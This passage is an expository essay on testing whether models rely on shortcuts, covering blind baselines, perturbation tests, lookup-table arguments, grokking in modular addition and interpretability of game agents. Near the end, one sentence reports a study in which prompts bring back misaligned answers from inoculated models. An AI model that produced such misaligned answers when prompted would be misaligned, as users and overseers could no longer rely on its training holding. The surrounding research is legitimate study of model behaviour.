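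Paired scoring can also reveal side effects of attempted fixes. One prompt told models to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 got nearly the same number of constrained scenarios right, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it applied constraints that weren't there. Automatic grading can miss such errors or report ones that aren't there. When Li and colleagues told the grading model which constraint a pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the unconstrained versions as wrong.

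The car-wash problem persists. Models still do worst when an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the ten models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

### What a model could score without looking

A score means little unless we know the *blind baseline*, which is the score a model could get without using the information under test. The always-cautious model would score 100% on the constrained scenarios, and the classifier that reads only one sentence gets 54.3% on MNLI, where guessing gets about a third. Researchers can sometimes calculate a blind baseline before running any model.

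Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, did this for models that watch a video of a falling droplet and report measurements. A ruler in the picture gives the scale. The researchers digitally relabelled it so that the correct scale was the original value in a third of cases, half of it in another third, and double in the rest. If a model can't infer the scale from anything else, and no single answer is close enough to count as correct for two versions, the best it can do without looking at the ruler is

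$$\max_j\,p_j=\tfrac13,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of cases with scale $j$.

The three models tested got 0 of 243, 1 of 240 and 0 of 243 scales right. They mostly reported round numbers, such as 1 millimetre between marks, although the ruler's original spacing was 1.5875 millimetres. The researchers then told each model to ignore the video and always report the original value. All three did so and scored exactly one third, far better than when they were asked to read the ruler. Someone who saw only that score might have mistaken it for evidence that the models were measuring the spacing.

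### Why one change isn't enough

Suppose a droplet moves 100 pixels in a hundredth of a second, and the ruler shows that each pixel is 0.1 millimetres. It has moved 10 millimetres, so its speed is 1 metre per second. A model could get this right by counting pixels and reading the ruler, by counting pixels but always assuming 0.1 millimetres per pixel, or by always answering 1 metre per second.

The video could be changed in two ways. In the first, new labels double the lengths marked on the ruler, so each pixel stands for 0.2 millimetres and the correct speed doubles. In the second, the whole picture, including the ruler, is twice as large. The droplet then crosses 200 pixels, but each stands for 0.05 millimetres, so the correct speed stays the same.

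| Strategy | Original video | Ruler relabelled | Picture enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts pixels and reads the ruler | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Counts pixels, ignores the ruler | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Always gives the same answer | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

Relabelling the ruler identifies only the first strategy, and enlarging the picture identifies only the second, so both tests are needed to tell all three apart. If the picture is only enlarged, a model that ignores the video completely looks as if it is measuring correctly. Making the ruler's new labels ten times larger instead of two wouldn't help, because the second and third strategies don't use the labels.

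Khanbayov and colleagues prove a general version for models whose answer is a product of powers of the inputs. With $n$ inputs $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the answer is $\kappa\,v_1^{\theta_1}\cdots v_n^{\theta_n}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant and $\theta_i$ is 0 if the model ignores input $i$. If a change multiplies each input by $a_i$, the answer changes by a factor $r$, with

$$\ln r=\theta_1\ln a_1+\dots+\theta_n\ln a_n.$$

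Each change to the video therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown exponents. Finding $n$ unknowns takes at least $n$ independent equations, and so at least $n$ different kinds of change. The droplet test needs a third kind of change, because the prompt also states the video's frame rate and a model might ignore it.

Real models may not fit this formula. Halving the ruler's labels multiplied the average speed reported by Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 0.79, and doubling them multiplied it by 0.81. The ruler's exponent would be 0.33 in the first case and −0.31 in the second, so no single exponent describes the model's behavior. It behaved much like a model that gives a constant answer with some drift. The other two models' results didn't clearly match any of the three strategies. These results all come from 27 clips of one experimental set-up.

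The researchers also checked whether the models failed only because they couldn't read the ruler. They supplied the scale as text, which left the models to count pixels and convert them. None of the three models then responded to the changes as a model that measures should, so difficulty reading the ruler doesn't fully explain the failures. The models may be unable to do the conversion, or the unfamiliar mixture of text and video may have kept them from using an ability they have. Distinguishing between these explanations would require another control that varied only the format of the prompt.

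## What looking inside the model adds

If two models would behave differently in some situation, they must also differ inside, even if they pass all the same tests. Researchers can read a network's weights and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In principle, they could use these to work out which rule a model follows without waiting for conditions to change.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) made the stronger claim that how a system produces its answers partly determines whether it is intelligent at all. He imagined a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers first list every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and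 types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine searches for conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

Block's machine replies sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves aren't evidence that he is brilliant. Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as this one, don't count as intelligence. He doesn't require an intelligent system to work the way people do.

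### Why no model is a giant table

The standard reply is that the machine couldn't exist. Block himself estimates that an hour's conversation would require a list of about $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is arguing against a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

For actual models, the physical limit matters more. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a conversation such a table could cover. He assumes that speech carries about 5 bits per word at 200 words per minute, or 16.7 bits per second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. A memory the size of the universe, packed far more densely than any real device, would hold about $2^{610}$ bits, enough to cover 610/16.7, or about 37, seconds of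 conversation. Making the universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. The limit falls to about 27 seconds once Shieber allows for the time signals take to cross the memory.

Levesque (2009) makes the same point about arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*. A table of the sums of every list of twenty ten-digit numbers would need $10^{200}$ entries. A table with only $10^{20}$ entries would almost never contain a list chosen at random. But a short booklet could explain how to add column by column, using a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums. Levesque argues that someone who memorised the booklet would really be adding, even if they had never heard of addition.

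So correct answers to enough unfamiliar questions show that a system isn't just looking up answers in a table. Yetman applies this reasoning to a language model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. When researchers excluded a quarter of the possible games from its training data, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, compared with 99.99% for a model trained without this exclusion.

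This doesn't settle whether a model follows a cue, because shortcuts are compact too. Yetman discusses a translator that files words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has never seen "kitty", but the word shares three pairs with "kitten", so the translator correctly gives the French word for kitten. Yetman points out that such a system represents features of its input and doesn't merely retrieve stored answers. But its general rule still relies on a cue, so it could wrongly give the same translation for "kitchen", which also shares three pairs with "kitten".

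McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to Block's argument for a different reason. An automatic procedure could in principle turn an intelligent program into a table of all its replies. McDermott argues that this table would be an optimised version of the program, with as much claim to intelligence. It is easier to determine whether a model relies on a cue than whether it is intelligent, because reliance on a cue depends on which features affect the model's answers.

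### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail how a small network, a one-layer transformer, does addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 30 is 17 rather than 130. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

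The network places each number on a circle, at an angle of

$$w_k a=\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,a$$

for number $a$, where $k$ is a frequency that determines how far each step goes around the circle. It then combines the two inputs with school trigonometry. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs,

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\,\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

and similarly for the sine. This adds the two angles. Finally, it gives each candidate answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

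With $k=14$, each step is 44.6 degrees. After removing full turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 30 is at 258.1 degrees. Their sum is 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after removing another full turn, which is where 17 lies. But 25 lies at 35.0 degrees, so its score is almost as high as 17's. The network avoids such near-ties by adding the scores from five frequencies. The table simplifies the calculation by using equal weights.

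| Candidate answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines reduced error on unseen pairs further, so whatever the account left out was not helping the network.

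Looking inside this network revealed more about how it learned than about whether it answers correctly, which anyone can check by testing all 12,769 pairs. The network got every training pair right early on but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured the error with only the five frequencies left in place and found that the trigonometric mechanism had been developing well before accuracy rose. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers. For a while, the network contained both memorised answers and a general rule, but its accuracy on new pairs gave little sign of the rule. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to measure only because they had already analysed the finished network.

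Evidence from inside a network can also fit more than one explanation. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes later work by Zhong and colleagues (2023), who named this algorithm the Clock and found that networks can also learn another, the Pizza, or a mixture of the two. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a description based on either algorithm accounts for 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the other, so a good fit isn't enough to identify the algorithm. A better test is how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the two inputs, because it depends on that difference much more in a Pizza network than in a Clock network.

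### Arithmetic in language models

Unlike a network trained only on addition, a general language model learns arithmetic alongside many other things. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) examined how such models do short sums. They found the parts of each model that affected its answers, then looked at individual neurons in those parts. Many neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as an input or a result within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern.

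Suppose the question is 47 + 36. One group of neurons might raise the probability of answers between 80 and 90, and another might raise the probability of answers ending in 3. Neither group can determine the answer alone, but together they single out 83. Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of such heuristics accounted for most of the models' accuracy, and concluded that the models used neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers.

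These heuristics differ from using grass as a cue for cows, because the size and last digit of a sum do depend on the numbers being added. But heuristics that cover familiar numbers may not work for longer ones, whereas column addition does. A model can therefore use the right features and still lack a rule that works in new conditions.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found instead that similar models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. Both accounts could be partly right, since a neuron that responds to a range of results might be one component of a trigonometric calculation. But they suggest different behavior on unfamiliar numbers, so a developer would still need to test the models on such numbers.

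### Maps and orbits

A model's predictions can be accurate even if it hasn't learned the structure that makes them true. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave legal turns and found valid routes between new pairs of places. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' answers, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others.

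When detours were forced at only about 1% of steps, the share of valid routes from a model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A model trained on random journeys had a more accurate map and handled detours much better, which supports the view that broader training helps models learn the task.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* It examines which structure a model relies on when it learns something new:

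1. Choose the structure that the model is supposed to have learned, such as the position of the pieces in Othello.
2. Make many small datasets in which the label depends only on that structure. In Othello, two different sequences of moves that lead to the same board always get the same label.
3. Train a separate copy of the model briefly on each dataset.
4. Test each copy on new inputs. If the model relies on the board, its copies should treat two sequences alike when they lead to the same board and be able to tell them apart when they don't.

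The researchers applied this idea to a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A model that had learned this law should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. After further training on forces, the transformer predicted them poorly. The researchers also searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions, and found formulas that made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

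In Othello, the models tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, probably because training rewarded them only for predicting moves.

Neither study identified the mechanism directly from the network's weights. Researchers using the probe infer what a model has learned from how it learns something else, and brief training may not reveal everything it has learned. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) had already decoded the Othello board from a model's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. So a model can use a representation of the board to choose moves without relying on it when it learns a new task.

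### Inside the game-playing agents

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin raise a similar question about what an agent perceives and what it pursues. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent trained on the standard game and found visual features that responded to recognisable objects, including coins, enemies and saws. When they edited the weights so that the agent could no longer detect saws, it failed more often because of saws in particular, which showed that it had used the saw feature to avoid them.

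A feature that represents the coin is harder to interpret, because an agent could use the coin to recognise the end of the level without valuing the coin itself. Finding the feature wouldn't show where the agent would go if someone moved the coin.

Hilton and colleagues also found that agents trained on more levels did better on new levels and had features that were easier to interpret. They suggested that varied training produces both effects, but their finding doesn't show that an agent with interpretable features has the intended goal.

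Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came closer to finding a goal inside an agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied one of the maze agents trained with cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, grids of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. They could often send the agent towards a chosen square by editing these activations, although this worked better for some squares than others.

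The agent therefore used an internal signal for the cheese's position, as well as a tendency to head for the top-right corner. But the edit is like showing a moth a lamp that isn't there. A moth that flies towards it is responding to the light it perceives, but may not be planning or representing a goal. The experiment is good evidence about what guides the agent, but weaker evidence that the agent plans or represents a goal.

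### From a mechanism to a prediction

Information can be present in a network without affecting its behaviour. Yetman compares this to a street map, which carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the printing factory. A driver uses only the information about the streets. In the network that adds modulo 113, the first layer encodes six frequencies, but later layers make significant use of only five. The bird classifiers whose last layer researchers retrained had also learned more than they used.

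Similarity between a model's activations and human brain activity is weak evidence for the same reason. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur's developers reported that this training made its activations more like human brain activity, but Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without it could also show high similarity. They argue that such similarity can arise because people and models receive similar tasks, even if they solve them differently.

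Editing a model's activations tests whether it uses the information they contain, but an edit can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that an edit can change a model's answer in the expected way by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Researchers may then conclude that the model relies on a mechanism it doesn't ordinarily use.

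A correct explanation of how a model handles familiar inputs may also fail on unfamiliar ones. Midway through training, the modular addition network had memorised the answers to its training pairs and was also developing a general rule. Someone who studied it only on those pairs could have found the memorised answers and missed the rule. In another network, unfamiliar inputs might activate a shortcut rather than a general rule.

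The best way to check an account of a model's internals is to use it to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Varma, Shah and colleagues did this in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). They proposed that training with a penalty on large weights favours whichever mechanism gives confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general rule does not, so training should favour the rule only above some critical number of examples. This implies that a network which has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples. When the researchers tried this, accuracy on unseen examples fell back as predicted.

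That experiment changed the training data of small networks, so it doesn't show that researchers can predict how a finished language model will respond to new inputs. Kwon and colleagues came closer in their 2026 study of inoculated models, where they found that a model's internal states helped to predict how strongly different prompts would bring back misaligned answers. But researchers already knew about that behaviour, and predicting a new failure is harder.

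*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural networks' internal mechanisms, says it isn't clear whether current methods for studying these mechanisms can deal with the critical failures that behavioural methods handle poorly. It lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks, and cites calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims. To make such a claim about a suspected cue, researchers would state in advance which new inputs should make the model fail and which similar inputs should not. They would then run a conflict test on both.
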